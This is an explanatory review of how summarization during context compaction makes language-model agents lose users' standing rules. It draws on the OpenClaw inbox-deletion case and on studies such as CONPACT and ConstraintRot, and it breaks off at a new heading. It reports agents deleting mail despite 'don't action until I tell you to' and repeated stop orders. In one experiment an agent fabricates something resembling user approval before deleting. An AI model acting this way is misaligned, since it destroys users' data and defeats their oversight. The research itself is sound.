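# How Objectives Change When Language Models Summarize and Retell Them

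## How an objective comes to depend on a chain of summaries

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task largely unattended. The model issues a command, such as a mailbox search, reads the result and chooses the next command, sometimes for hours. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the software around it periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes. That summary also covers the user's request, and on a long job a model later summarizes the summary. The request may stay intact, shift toward what the model would have done anyway, or become a different instruction.

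### The inbox case of February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran the open-source agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she pointed it at one more inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on the real one the agent started deleting mail. Willison describes screenshots in which she asks at 6:00 p.m. what is going on and orders the agent to stop three times by 6:03, while it keeps issuing commands to trash old mail. She stopped it by killing the processes on the Mac mini.

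She said that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the replacement of earlier text by a summary, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. The post had close to 10 million views by early March, when speakers discussed the case on the main stage at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, as Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

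This all rests on Yue's own account. TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened to the inbox, according to the copy of its article in poweredbyai.app's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to her and draws on a single press report. None of these accounts reproduces the summary, so the claim that it lacked her rule is an inference from what the agent did next. Other explanations are possible. Yue had deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's configuration files, but she told a commenter quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she might have missed something and had not worked that part out. TechCrunch suggested that the agent had fallen back on its instructions for the test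 inbox. A lost rule also would not explain why the later orders to stop had no effect.

Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered being told not to act without approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. This is weak evidence that the rule was still in the agent's context during the deletions, because her question had just restated the rule and a model could write that reply from the question alone.

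### What the agent has after compaction

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can take in at once. The user's messages, the model's replies and the output of every command all count toward it. Tool output is usually what fills it, and Navid (2025), in *Automatic Context Compaction*, notes that workflows heavy in tool calls use up the window quickly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built a test mailbox of 460 emails that came to about 157,000 tokens, more than a 128,000-token window can hold. Some newer models accept up to a million tokens, which postpones the problem. Keeping the text short still helps, because response quality declines as a conversation grows, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*.

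Compaction replaces an agent's earlier context with a shorter version so that work can continue. Wang and colleagues define it formally. Let $H$ be the history so far, $\ell(H)$ its length in tokens, and $L$ the model's limit. Compaction starts when $\ell(H) \geq \alpha L$, where $\alpha$ is a fraction that the developer sets, and from then on the system uses $C(H)$ in place of $H$. $C(H)$ can be a summary, but the *Compaction* page in the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing software also describes trimming the history and removing items such as old tool results. Most deployed systems use summaries written by a model, the summarizer. At 100,000 tokens of input, the compacted versions that Wang and colleagues measured were on average 182 times shorter than the original, which leaves a few hundred tokens for the request, the work done and the work remaining.

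The summarizer also has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. *KVMem* (2026) formalizes the consequence. If two different histories, $H_1$ and $H_2$, have the same summary, $C(H_1) = C(H_2)$, an agent that sees only the summary cannot tell which history occurred. For example, suppose the user forbids deletion in $H_1$ and doesn't mention it in $H_2$. If the summary omits the ban, the agent cannot recover it, however careful it is.

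The argument holds only while the summary is all the agent has, and systems differ on this. OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction* (2026), documentation from shortly before Yue's incident, describes a context made of the summary plus the recent messages. A rule given at the start of a long inbox review would probably no longer be among them by the time the mail had filled the window. According to a later version, OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the full conversation stays on disk, but the model does not see it on its next turn. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes an older form of the company's service that drops every message before the summary.

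Other designs keep the original request. *RECAP* (2026), which trains agents to work with compaction, keeps the original task prompt and adds the new summary and the agent's latest action with its result. The software in *FOCUS* (2026) also leaves the user's original request beside the summary, although the prompt describes the summarizing model's reply as "the only thing that survives this fold". Keeping the request protects what the user wrote at the start but does less for a rule added midway. According to Tom's Hardware, Yue gave her rule when the agent was already working on other mailboxes.

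### From one summary to a chain

A transmission chain is a series of steps in which each model sees only the text that the previous one produced. The children's game of telephone is the familiar version with people. If $x_0$ is the original objective and $R$ the act of retelling, the chain is

$$x_{n+1} = R(x_n),$$

and nobody after the first step reads $x_0$.

Compaction produces something close to this. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the loop in current agents, the summary becomes part of the agent's state, new work accumulates behind it, and the next compaction operates on both. With $s_n$ for the summary after $n$ compactions and $h_{n+1}$ for the work done since, that gives

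$$s_{n+1} = C(s_n \oplus h_{n+1}),$$

where $\oplus$ means that the second text follows the first. An objective stated only in the first stretch of work reaches the tenth summary by way of the nine before it. The new material $h_{n+1}$ makes this different from a pure game of telephone. It competes with the objective for space in the next summary, but it can also help, since the agent may repeat a rule while working and the user may state it again. If the system inserts the original request at every step, the chain is broken for that request and continues only for everything else.

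The same structure appears when one agent passes work to another. The compaction prompt in *RECAP* treats both cases alike, asking for a handoff summary "for another agent that will resume the original task" even though the same model may resume it. When a different model takes over, it interprets the first model's summary in its own way.

### What an objective contains

It is easy to think of an objective as the thing to be produced. For a chain of summaries that is too coarse, because the parts of a request don't all fare alike. Here is an invented request to an email assistant:

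> Go through my inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Don't delete anything until I confirm, because some of these threads are evidence in a contract dispute. I'd rather keep a hundred newsletters than lose one message from a client. Mail from the old booking system is probably useless, but I'm not sure.

The task goal is the result the agent is to produce, which here is a list of suggestions. A careless reader could think the goal is an emptier inbox.

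"Delete nothing until I confirm" is a side constraint, a standing rule on how the agent may do the task. Wang and colleagues identify a side constraint by whether removing it would leave the task goal intact but change which behaviours are acceptable. The rule applies until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends. They sort such rules by what they govern, including the actions an agent may take, the information it may reveal, the steps it must follow, its choice between equally good options, and the form of its answers.

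The remark about the contract dispute is a reason. The agent can use it to extend the rule to cases the user did not mention, such as whether it may forward a thread to someone outside or merge two copies of it. The sentence about newsletters and clients sets a priority for when caution and tidiness conflict. In the last sentence, the user expresses doubt by marking a claim about the booking system as a guess, so the agent should consider asking about those messages. From here on, "objective" means the task goal together with its side constraints and any reasons, priorities or doubts that came with them.

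A summary meant to let work continue needs to include the task goal, since the next agent can do nothing without it. Side constraints are more likely to be lost. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that an agent can recover a requirement on the product from its own earlier output, but not a requirement on its conduct. For example, a half-finished program still shows which programming language the user wanted, but if the agent was told not to delete emails, an inbox with nothing deleted looks the same as one it hasn't processed yet.

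### Three things that can happen to it

**The content is kept.** The wording can change, as long as someone who reads only the latest summary could state every part of the objective with its original force. For the email request, a short summary is enough if it includes the instructions to suggest deletions and act only after confirmation, and notes that some threads are legal evidence, client mail matters more than tidiness, and booking-system mail may be useless. Checking the summary against the original item by item would show whether the content was kept. A summary can read well, and the agent can still be working on email, even when parts of the objective are missing.

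**The text converges toward the model's defaults.** A retelling can drift toward the model's prior, meaning what the model treats as likely before it reads the text. The email request might become "help the user clean up the inbox by identifying newsletters, promotions and outdated notifications", which is roughly what anyone might expect an inbox assistant to do. A single chain cannot establish convergence. Evidence would be that chains from different objectives end up resembling one another, or that the end point matches what the same model produces without such instructions. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) partly tested for this by planting 20 project constraints that deliberately differed from the usual choices, so that a return to the usual would be visible. Many were gone after repeated compaction, and the paper calls the result "silent reversion to defaults".

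**The objective is distorted into another one.** The summary contains an instruction that the user did not give and that the model would not have supplied unprompted. In "Delete the booking-system mail, which the user considers useless", for example, every word has a source in the original, but the summary has dropped the doubt and turned a guess into an order. Showing distortion requires tracing the new instruction to the sentence it came from and checking that the model would not have supplied it by default.

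Convergence and distortion are hard to tell apart in individual cases. In one session of a controlled repeat of the inbox case, Wang and colleagues found a summary that had turned a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional and spam mail. The user never asked for that, which suggests distortion, but it is also a common request for an email assistant, so it could be convergence. Telling which it was would require comparing it with sessions that began with other requests. Omission is a separate matter. A missing rule shows that the summary dropped it, and what fills the gap depends on the model that acts next.

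### The text and the behaviour

All three outcomes describe a text, and a text can change without changing what the agent does. Retention is the share of stated items still present in the text after one or more steps. Compliance is whether the agent's behaviour follows a constraint, whatever the text contains. Wang and colleagues measure the two separately. One model reads the compacted context and judges whether it still conveys the constraint's meaning. Another model continues from that context and must choose between an answer that respects the constraint and one that breaks it.

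An agent may comply with a rule that its summary has lost because it would have behaved that way anyway. In the controlled repeat, most sessions whose summary had lost the ban still had no deletion. Wang and colleagues therefore also test models that never received the constraint, since compliance could otherwise be mistaken for remembering the rule. An agent may also break a rule that is still in its context.

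Summaries can also change an agent's behaviour in ways that a list of missing items would not show. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gave agents at fixed decision points either a summary, a truncated history of the same size or the full history, and sampled 24 next actions under each condition. Agents working from the summary more often continued when they should have stopped. The study could not fully determine whether the summary left something out, misdescribed the progress made, or contained the right information that the agent then used badly.

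In Yue's case, only the agent's behaviour is on record, and what the summary said is conjecture. Developers can be in the same position with their own agents. OpenAI's compaction service returns an encrypted summary, so a developer who relies on it may be able to see whether the agent keeps a rule, but cannot read the summary to check whether the rule is still there.

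## What a single summary keeps and what it drops

### One compaction, step by step

Most agent software starts compaction at 90 to 95% of the context window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Its experiments used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that compares the tokens used so far with a fixed budget after each of the model's turns. Before compaction, OpenCode can also replace older command output with a short placeholder. It keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent output and only replaces the rest if doing so frees at least 20,000 tokens.

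When the history reaches the limit, the software adds a request for a summary to the end and sends everything to the summarizer, usually the same model that is doing the task. Three of these requests show how differently developers treat the user's rules.

| Prompt | Form of the summary | On the user's rules | On the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default | Free text | No explicit mention | State, next steps, things learned |
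| Pi, which OpenClaw uses | A template with fixed headings | A section for "Constraints & Preferences" | Goal, progress, key decisions, next steps, critical context |
| OpenCode | Free text covering a list of topics | "Key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist" | Work done and under way, files, next steps, technical decisions |

The Anthropic prompt gives the purpose of the summary as continuity, so that the model can "continue to make progress towards solving the task". A summarizer could follow this prompt fully without mentioning any rules. The Pi prompt has a section for rules, where the summarizer is supposed to write "(none)" if the user gave none. If the summarizer overlooks a rule, the next model may read that no rules exist, which is worse than reading a summary that doesn't mention rules. If Yue's copy of OpenClaw used this prompt, the summary had a section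 where her instruction belonged.

The software then discards the history and builds a new context. In the OpenCode experiments, this context consists of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the summary and an instruction to continue, but not the user's original request. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well agents finish tasks after a compaction, keeps the system prompt and the original task instruction word for word, much as *RECAP* does.

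In the coding tasks of Chen and colleagues, the summary appears as if it were an earlier message from the model itself. A user message follows, saying that the working files already contain the earlier progress and telling the agent to continue and finish. Even a rule that the summarizer keeps therefore reaches the agent as the model's own words instead of the user's.

### Summaries stay short however long the history is

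Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, had four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) summarize histories of about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens. The longest histories were 48 times as long as the shortest, but their summaries were only about three times as long on average, at 3,015 tokens compared with 981. The average summary therefore fell from 48% of the history's length to 3%. Wang and colleagues saw even less growth. With the Anthropic prompt, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 672 tokens for a 10,000-token history of tool use and 857 for a 100,000-token one.

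Cim and colleagues suggest that models learned a typical length from the summaries in their training data, which often run to half a page or a page. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also conclude that the wording of the prompt barely affects length, but their own figures for gpt-oss-120b contradict this. With 96,000 tokens of input on one benchmark, a request for a concise summary produced about 800 tokens (0.79% of the input), and a request for a very detailed one produced about 4,000 (4.16%). The gap was similar on a second benchmark. Even the very detailed summaries were less than a twentieth the length of the input.

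The same history can also produce very different summaries. When Cim and colleagues ran each compaction ten times on the same input, the length of gpt-oss-120b's summaries had a standard deviation of 20% of the mean at 4,000 tokens and 69% at 96,000. The average similarity in meaning between runs, on a scale where 1 is identical, fell from 0.83 to 0.62. So the fact that a user's rule survived one compaction is little evidence that it will survive the next.

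Whether a summary keeps a rule depends on which sentences the summarizer picks out. Lack of room is not a good explanation for losing one, since "Reply in bullet points only, no paragraphs" takes about ten tokens and would easily fit in an 850-token summary.

### The CONPACT measurements

The most detailed test of this is CONPACT, an evaluation suite that Wang and colleagues published in August 2026. They wrote 15 side constraints, three for each of five types. The types, with an example of each, are action (draft emails but never send them), information (don't use the user's name), process (always search the web before answering), preference (give measurements in metric units) and output (reply in bullet points only).

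Each constraint was then inserted into existing conversations from three sources, cut to about 100,000 tokens (80% of a 128,000-token window). The chat histories join about 128 conversations on related topics and contain 257 user messages on average. The tool-use histories join about seven agent sessions and contain nine user messages. Each research history is a single long run that follows one question. With 50 histories from each source, every summarizer was tested on 750 cases per source. By default, the constraint appears once, in the first user message, introduced by "For the rest of this session".

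GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary contained the rule, accepting paraphrases but not vague similarity. A person who labelled 50 of the summaries without seeing these verdicts agreed with all of them, and Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed on 98.5% of 1,985. The verdicts on whether the text contains the rule are therefore fairly reliable.

Retention percentages were as follows. Of the two methods at the top, one keeps the last five turns and the other, LLMLingua-2, deletes tokens it scores as unimportant. Neither uses a summarizing model.

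| Method or summarizer | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
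| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The reported average of 17% of constraints retained matches the plain mean of these 24 numbers, but it combines very different results. The six numbers from the two methods without a summarizer are near zero, the open-weight models average about 9%, and GPT-5.4-mini averages about 50%. GPT-5.4-mini also worked under different conditions, with histories of 220,000 tokens and 300 cases per source, because it has a larger context window.

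In the bottom row, the same model with the same prompt kept 98% of the constraints in the research histories but 6.7% in the chats. Wang and colleagues point to the chats' shifting topics and to the greater distance between the rule and the summary request when a chat has many turns. A template with one heading for the goal may also suit a session with one question but fit a chat with hundreds of requests badly. GPT-5.4-mini did better on the chats with the looser Anthropic prompt, keeping 28.3% of the constraints, but gpt-oss-120b kept almost none with either prompt.

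One objection to the design is that the constraint was added to histories in which the assistant never received it. Nothing the assistant does afterwards reflects the rule, so a summarizer might reasonably treat the sentence as a stray remark. A fourth collection partly addresses this objection. It contains 126 constraints that were already in GitHub issues (reports of problems in software projects), together with the runs of 90,000 to 110,000 tokens in which coding agents resolved those issues. One constraint, for example, is to ignore runtime errors about tracing information. No method retained more than 28.6% of these constraints.

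Most methods still retained more of these constraints than of the inserted ones. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, compared with at most 0.4% of the inserted constraints, because in some runs the agent had repeated the rule while working. The collection does not fully answer the objection, because the same open-weight models wrote the summaries and the definition of a constraint was broader, including restrictions on the finished code.

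### What raises or lowers retention

Retention is much higher for shorter histories. On the tool-use histories, it reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and declined as the input grew. This is a reason to compact early, but doing so also means compacting more often, and Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions.

A constraint's position matters about as much. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b retained 36% of the constraints in the first user message of a 100,000-token tool-use history, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the last message. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the summary request, which comes at the end. Their results with half the history support this explanation. Retention rose by 23 points for constraints in the first message, 13 for those in the middle and only one for those in the last, where the distance had hardly changed. Users tend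 to state their rules at the start, where retention was lowest.

A summary is also more likely to keep a rule that is stated repeatedly. In a test with gpt-oss-120b on the chat histories, most of the gain came between one and ten repetitions, with little more beyond about 30.

The wording of a constraint has a smaller effect on retention. The researchers compared a bare constraint with versions that opened with "For the rest of this session", with "This is an important constraint:", or with both. For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt on the tool-use histories, retention was 24.4% for the bare version, 36.3% with the session phrase, 38.3% with the emphasis and 37.1% with both. Either phrase helped, but using both did not help more than the emphasis alone.

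Changing the summary prompt helped more in some cases. The researchers added an instruction to the Anthropic prompt to keep every constraint that should govern later responses. On the chat histories, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but more than 60% of the rules still disappeared.

Retention also varied by type of rule. Averaged over the three sources, process constraints had the lowest retention with every summarizer, while preferences tended to have the highest, reaching 36% for gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt. This order did not always hold. On the tool-use histories, information constraints did slightly better than preferences, and in some cases action constraints did as badly as process constraints.

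### Rules in real coding sessions

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (October 2026) gives a much more favourable picture, based on real sessions. It uses a sample of 44 sessions with at least one compaction from SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions between programmers and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Sonnet 5 read the conversation up to the compaction, without seeing the summary, and listed the constraints that the user had stated explicitly and that still applied, 269 in total. In a separate pass, the model saw only the summary and the list, and judged whether an agent working from the summary alone would still know each constraint.

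The summaries kept 81% of the 269 constraints. They contradicted three of the others and omitted the rest. The loss rate depended strongly on the kind of constraint. The summaries lost 6.2% of the 96 feature requirements, which specify what to build, but 35.9% of the process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of the scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone.

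These percentages rest on small counts. There were 39 process instructions, so 35.9% means 14 lost, compared with six lost feature requirements. Constraints from one session also share a summary, so 269 constraints from 44 sessions carry less information than 269 independent cases would. The results also depend on the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol put the overall loss at 24.5%, compared with 19% for Sonnet. The two judges agreed on 88.8% of the constraints, and most of the disagreements were cases that Sonnet had counted as kept. The pattern across categories is more reliable than any single percentage, because under both judges feature requirements had the lowest loss, while process instructions and scope exclusions were well above average.

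### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

The two studies measured different mixtures, and several differences push in the same direction.

The most obvious difference between the studies is what they count as a constraint. A feature requirement is part of the task goal, so Wang and colleagues would not call it a side constraint. Without feature requirements, the SWE-chat figures show about 45 of 173 constraints lost, which lowers retention from 81% to about 74%. Retention is about 64% for process instructions and scope exclusions, the closest match to the rules in CONPACT. This narrows the gap between the studies, but most of it remains.

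The summarizers probably account for more. Within CONPACT itself, GPT-5.4-mini retained over five times as much as the open-weight models. The OpenCode experiments show a similar spread among stronger models given the same prompt. In one of their benchmarks, an agent must rebuild a program from scratch under rules against copying the original, using the internet and submitting anything but an original implementation. Averaged over all the summaries in a run, Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 of these three rules, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Part of this spread arises because the GPT models generally compacted more often, and later summaries start from poorer ones. But both GPT models already dropped more than one rule in the first summary. If the Claude models behind the SWE-chat sessions resembled Opus 4.6, high retention there would be expected.

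The text around the rule also differs between CONPACT and real sessions. In CONPACT's default setting, the rule appears once, at the start, where it is most likely to be lost, and the assistant's later turns don't mention it. In a real session, the user can state a rule at any point and repeat it when the agent breaks it, and the agent may mention it while working. Moving the rule to the end of the history raised gpt-oss-120b from 36% to 80% in one setting, so differences in position alone could account for a large part of the gap.

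The SWE-chat judge was also more lenient, accepting a constraint that the summary "states or clearly implies", whereas the CONPACT judge required a stated instruction. Claude Sonnet 5 also listed the constraints, with instructions to favour precision over quantity, and rules that are easy for one model to spot may also be easy for another to carry over. Still, replacing the SWE-chat judge changed the result by only about five points, so lenient judging cannot explain a gap of more than sixty.

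Nobody has run the summarizers from one study on the material of the other, so how much each factor matters is a guess. The first summaries in the program-rebuilding benchmark fall in between, leaving out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, or about 31%. In that benchmark, capable models worked on a real task, but the rules appeared only once, in the opening message. An estimate for another agent would depend on which of these settings it most resembles.

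### Summarizers released since mid-2026

The strongest summarizer CONPACT tested was GPT-5.4-mini, and stronger models have appeared since. Chen and colleagues tested twelve models as summarizers, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. They measured whether an agent can still finish the task, so their results do not show how many side constraints the newer models keep.

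The researchers started with 200 tasks that a fixed agent had solved in all three attempts: 79 web searches for obscure facts, 96 software repairs and 25 office-style tasks with files and tools. They stopped a successful run after 25, 50 or 75% of its steps and had each model compress the history to about 10% of its length in characters. The same agent then continued from the summary three times, with only as many steps as the original run had left. All the models had the same target length, which removes the differences in summary length that complicate other comparisons.

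On average the agent completed 56.7% of the tasks after compaction. Claude Opus 5 was the best summarizer (68.5%), followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash (65.5%), Kimi K3 (62.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59.5%), though the uncertainty ranges of these four overlap. The lowest of the twelve summarizers scored 46.0%.

The strict step limit makes these results look worse than an ordinary user would find them, because a run that takes one step more than the original counts as a failure even if the summary was good. The histories are also much shorter than those in CONPACT, with complete coding runs averaging 8,800 tokens. The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute scores, and it suggests that newer summarizers differ a good deal and still lose a lot of information.

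The three kinds of task behaved differently. In web search, success fell from 52.9% after an early compaction to 34.6% after a late one. In coding, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, even though the summarizer also had more history to compress at the later stage. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to where progress is stored. An agent can reread files it has edited, while search findings exist only in the conversation. They also ran the coding agent from the half-finished files with no history or summary. It still completed 66.7% of the tasks after an early stop, slightly more than with a summary. After a late stop, the summary raised success from 71.9% to 86.1%.

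### Do summaries keep only what the agent needs to continue?

The usual explanation for why summaries lose rules is that the model concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* offers this as a hypothesis, describing constraints as "not necessarily needed to continue, only to continue correctly". Wang and colleagues also describe summarizers as prioritizing continuity.

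Feature requirements survived far better than process instructions and scope exclusions in the SWE-chat sessions. The stated purpose of the Anthropic prompt is continuity, and adding an instruction to preserve constraints raised retention on the chat histories by more than 20 points. A small model that only had to look for rules in each user message, without writing a summary, found over 90% of the same constraints, so they are not hard to recognize.

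The explanation does not account for every finding. Retention more than doubled when a rule moved from the start of the history to the end, though its position does not change how useful it is for continuing the task. Distance from the request for a summary therefore has an effect separate from the summarizer's priorities. A preference for metric units also survived better than an instruction to search the web first, though an agent can continue without either. Prompt wording is only a partial explanation too. OpenCode's prompt asks directly for constraints that should persist, but the first summaries still lost almost a third of the anti-cheating rules.

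Repetition is a plausible alternative explanation for the SWE-chat result. A feature the user wants comes up repeatedly while the agent plans, writes the code and fixes the tests. An instruction to leave a file alone may never come up again, because obeying it produces no work to discuss. If summaries favour what the history mentions often, they would keep feature requirements more often than such instructions even if the model had no bias toward continuity. CONPACT shows that repetition raises retention, and the SWE-chat analysis did not count how often each constraint appeared. A cleaner test would state a product requirement and a conduct rule once each, side by side, and give the agent no reason to return to either.

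The explanation also overstates how well summaries work. Models may aim for continuity, but they often fail to achieve it. Chen and colleagues kept the task instruction word for word, and many runs still failed after compaction. Among failed runs, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work when the summary had left out something critical. In other cases, the summary presented a tentative finding as established, and the agent committed to it too early.

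By contrast, in the OpenCode experiments, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed when the compaction threshold varied from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Those agents could look up lost product requirements in their own files. Such lookups do not explain why the SWE-chat summaries kept 94% of these requirements, because the judge in that study looked only at the summary.

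## What an agent does once a rule has dropped out of the summary

A missing rule matters only when the agent faces a decision that the rule would have changed. Several experiments from 2026 put agents in such situations and measure how often they do what the user had forbidden.

### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation Yue had described. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b a mailbox and tools to list, read, delete and send mail. The user asked the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The software carried out deletions immediately, without an approval step, so the mail was safe only as long as the agent followed that instruction.

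Each listing returned up to 25 complete emails, and the context filled up as the agent worked through the inbox. When it passed 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b summarized it with the Pi prompt. The researchers collected 20 such summaries and continued from each one five times, each time with a different phrase such as "Continue." or "Go on." None of the phrases gave permission to delete anything.

No agent deleted mail before compaction. After compaction, agents deleted mail in 30 of the 100 sessions. They did so in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary still contained the rule, and in 28 of the 75 (37%) where it did not.

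These 100 sessions share 20 summaries, so they provide less information than 100 independent sessions would. The zero before compaction also comes from only 20 runs, each counted five times. The direction of the effect is clear, but the exact rates are uncertain.

The continuation phrase may also have contributed. "Continue." does not authorize deletion by itself, but an agent whose summary describes the job as deleting junk mail could take it as approval. The agent in the session mentioned earlier had such a summary and went on to delete ten emails.

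Wang and colleagues then repeated the 100 continuations with the rule added to the user's first message after compaction. Agents still deleted mail in 13 of them. In one, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and deleted an email. In another, the agent asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. One possible reason is that the old summary was still there, so some agents had both the rule and a summary that described the job as deletion. The experiment did not test whether correcting the summary would have worked better.

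### ConstraintRot

Evidence from one mailbox and one model cannot establish how general the problem is. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), which is separate from CompAct-Bench, tested seven models on a benchmark called ConstraintRot. Each of its nine tasks is a session that opens with a message stating a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The session continues with harmless work until the history is long enough to compact, then ends with a request to do something that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer.

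The last message contains everything the agent needs for the task, and the agent must respond with a single tool call. This makes it unlikely that an agent obeys the rule merely because it cannot do the task. A program then checks the call, for example whether the recipient's address is outside the permitted domain, so the violation rates do not depend on a model's judgement.

The main experiment has 1,323 episodes across seven conditions. Four conditions test attacks on the summary or a defence against losing rules. The results below show the percentage of episodes in which the agent broke the rule in the other three, with 27 episodes for each model in each condition.

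| Model | No rule given | Rule in full context | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

No model broke a rule it could still read in full context, but after one compaction the violation rate was 30%. In a repeat with five of the models and twice as many episodes per model, the rate rose by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 31 to 43).

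Chen also had a separate model judge whether each compacted context still conveyed the rule. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 cases where it had survived, but broke it in 38% of the 315 cases where it had not. These cases include some from the attack conditions. Chen rechecked 81 compaction episodes by majority vote of three judges, and agents broke the rule in none of the 18 where it had survived and 40% of the 63 where it had not. The judges agreed with one another only 62 to 83% of the time, and one of them marked every rule as lost, so the sorting into "survived" and "lost" is uncertain.

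This correlation could also arise if the rules that survive are easier to obey. To rule this out, Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary with the rule removed, and it broke the rule in 60% of episodes. The rate was 0% with the rule put back into the same summary, and also 0% with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. That history is short compared with the 100,000 tokens in the inbox experiment, so much longer contexts could still have a separate effect.

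### Shorter summaries and other ways of compacting

In another experiment, Chen varied the length limit of the summary. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that stayed in the summary fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, violations rose from 20% to 65%.

Chen deliberately set a tight word limit in the main experiment, where the violation rate was 30%. With a 300-word limit, the pooled rate in this sweep was only 7%. The summaries in CONPACT were mostly 300 to 900 tokens long, which is closer to the 300-word setting, but they covered far longer histories, which lowered retention. A real agent is likely to have a higher length limit than ConstraintRot's and much more history to summarize, so its violation rate could be higher or lower than 30%.

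Other methods of compaction lost rules too. When the software kept only the most recent messages, agents broke the rule in 38% of episodes, compared with 26% for an ordinary summary in the same test and 36% for a hierarchical one. When it kept the oldest and newest messages, the rate was 0%, because the rule was in the oldest message.

Chen found the same problem with the memory components of frameworks for building agents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule in 65% of 20 runs with LangGraph and 95% of 20 runs with LangMem's summarizer. With AutoGen's recent-messages buffer, which always dropped the rule, it did so in every run. GLM-5.1, which had not broken any rules in the main experiment, did so in 70% of runs with LangMem.

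Where the rule was stored also affected how much violations increased. They did not increase when the rule was in the system prompt, which the software did not compact. They rose by 50 points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory and 33 when it was in the output of a tool. Violations also rose in Chinese (42 points) and Spanish (22 points). Four rounds of compaction raised the violation rate to 78%.

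### The summarizer or the agent?

In the main experiment, the model that wrote the summary also acted on it, so a low violation rate could mean that it summarized well or that it behaved cautiously without the rule. Chen separated these explanations by having each of three models act on summaries written by all three. The test used only the five tasks with organization-specific rules, and each violation rate is based on 15 episodes.

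| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

Every agent did well with a summary from GLM. GLM itself broke the rule in 53% of episodes when it worked from a summary by either of the other two models, compared with 7% when it worked from its own. Its good result in the main experiment was therefore mostly due to its summaries. When one model hands work to another, a model that preserves rules well in its own summaries can still break them if its predecessor's summary is poor.

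Chen goes a little too far in concluding that violations depend on the summarizer and not the agent. With DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 14 of 15 episodes (93%) and Claude in 5 of 15 (33%), a large difference even for so small a sample. The summarizer largely determines whether the summary keeps the rule, but once the rule is gone, violations also depend on how the acting model behaves without it.

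### Falling back on trained defaults

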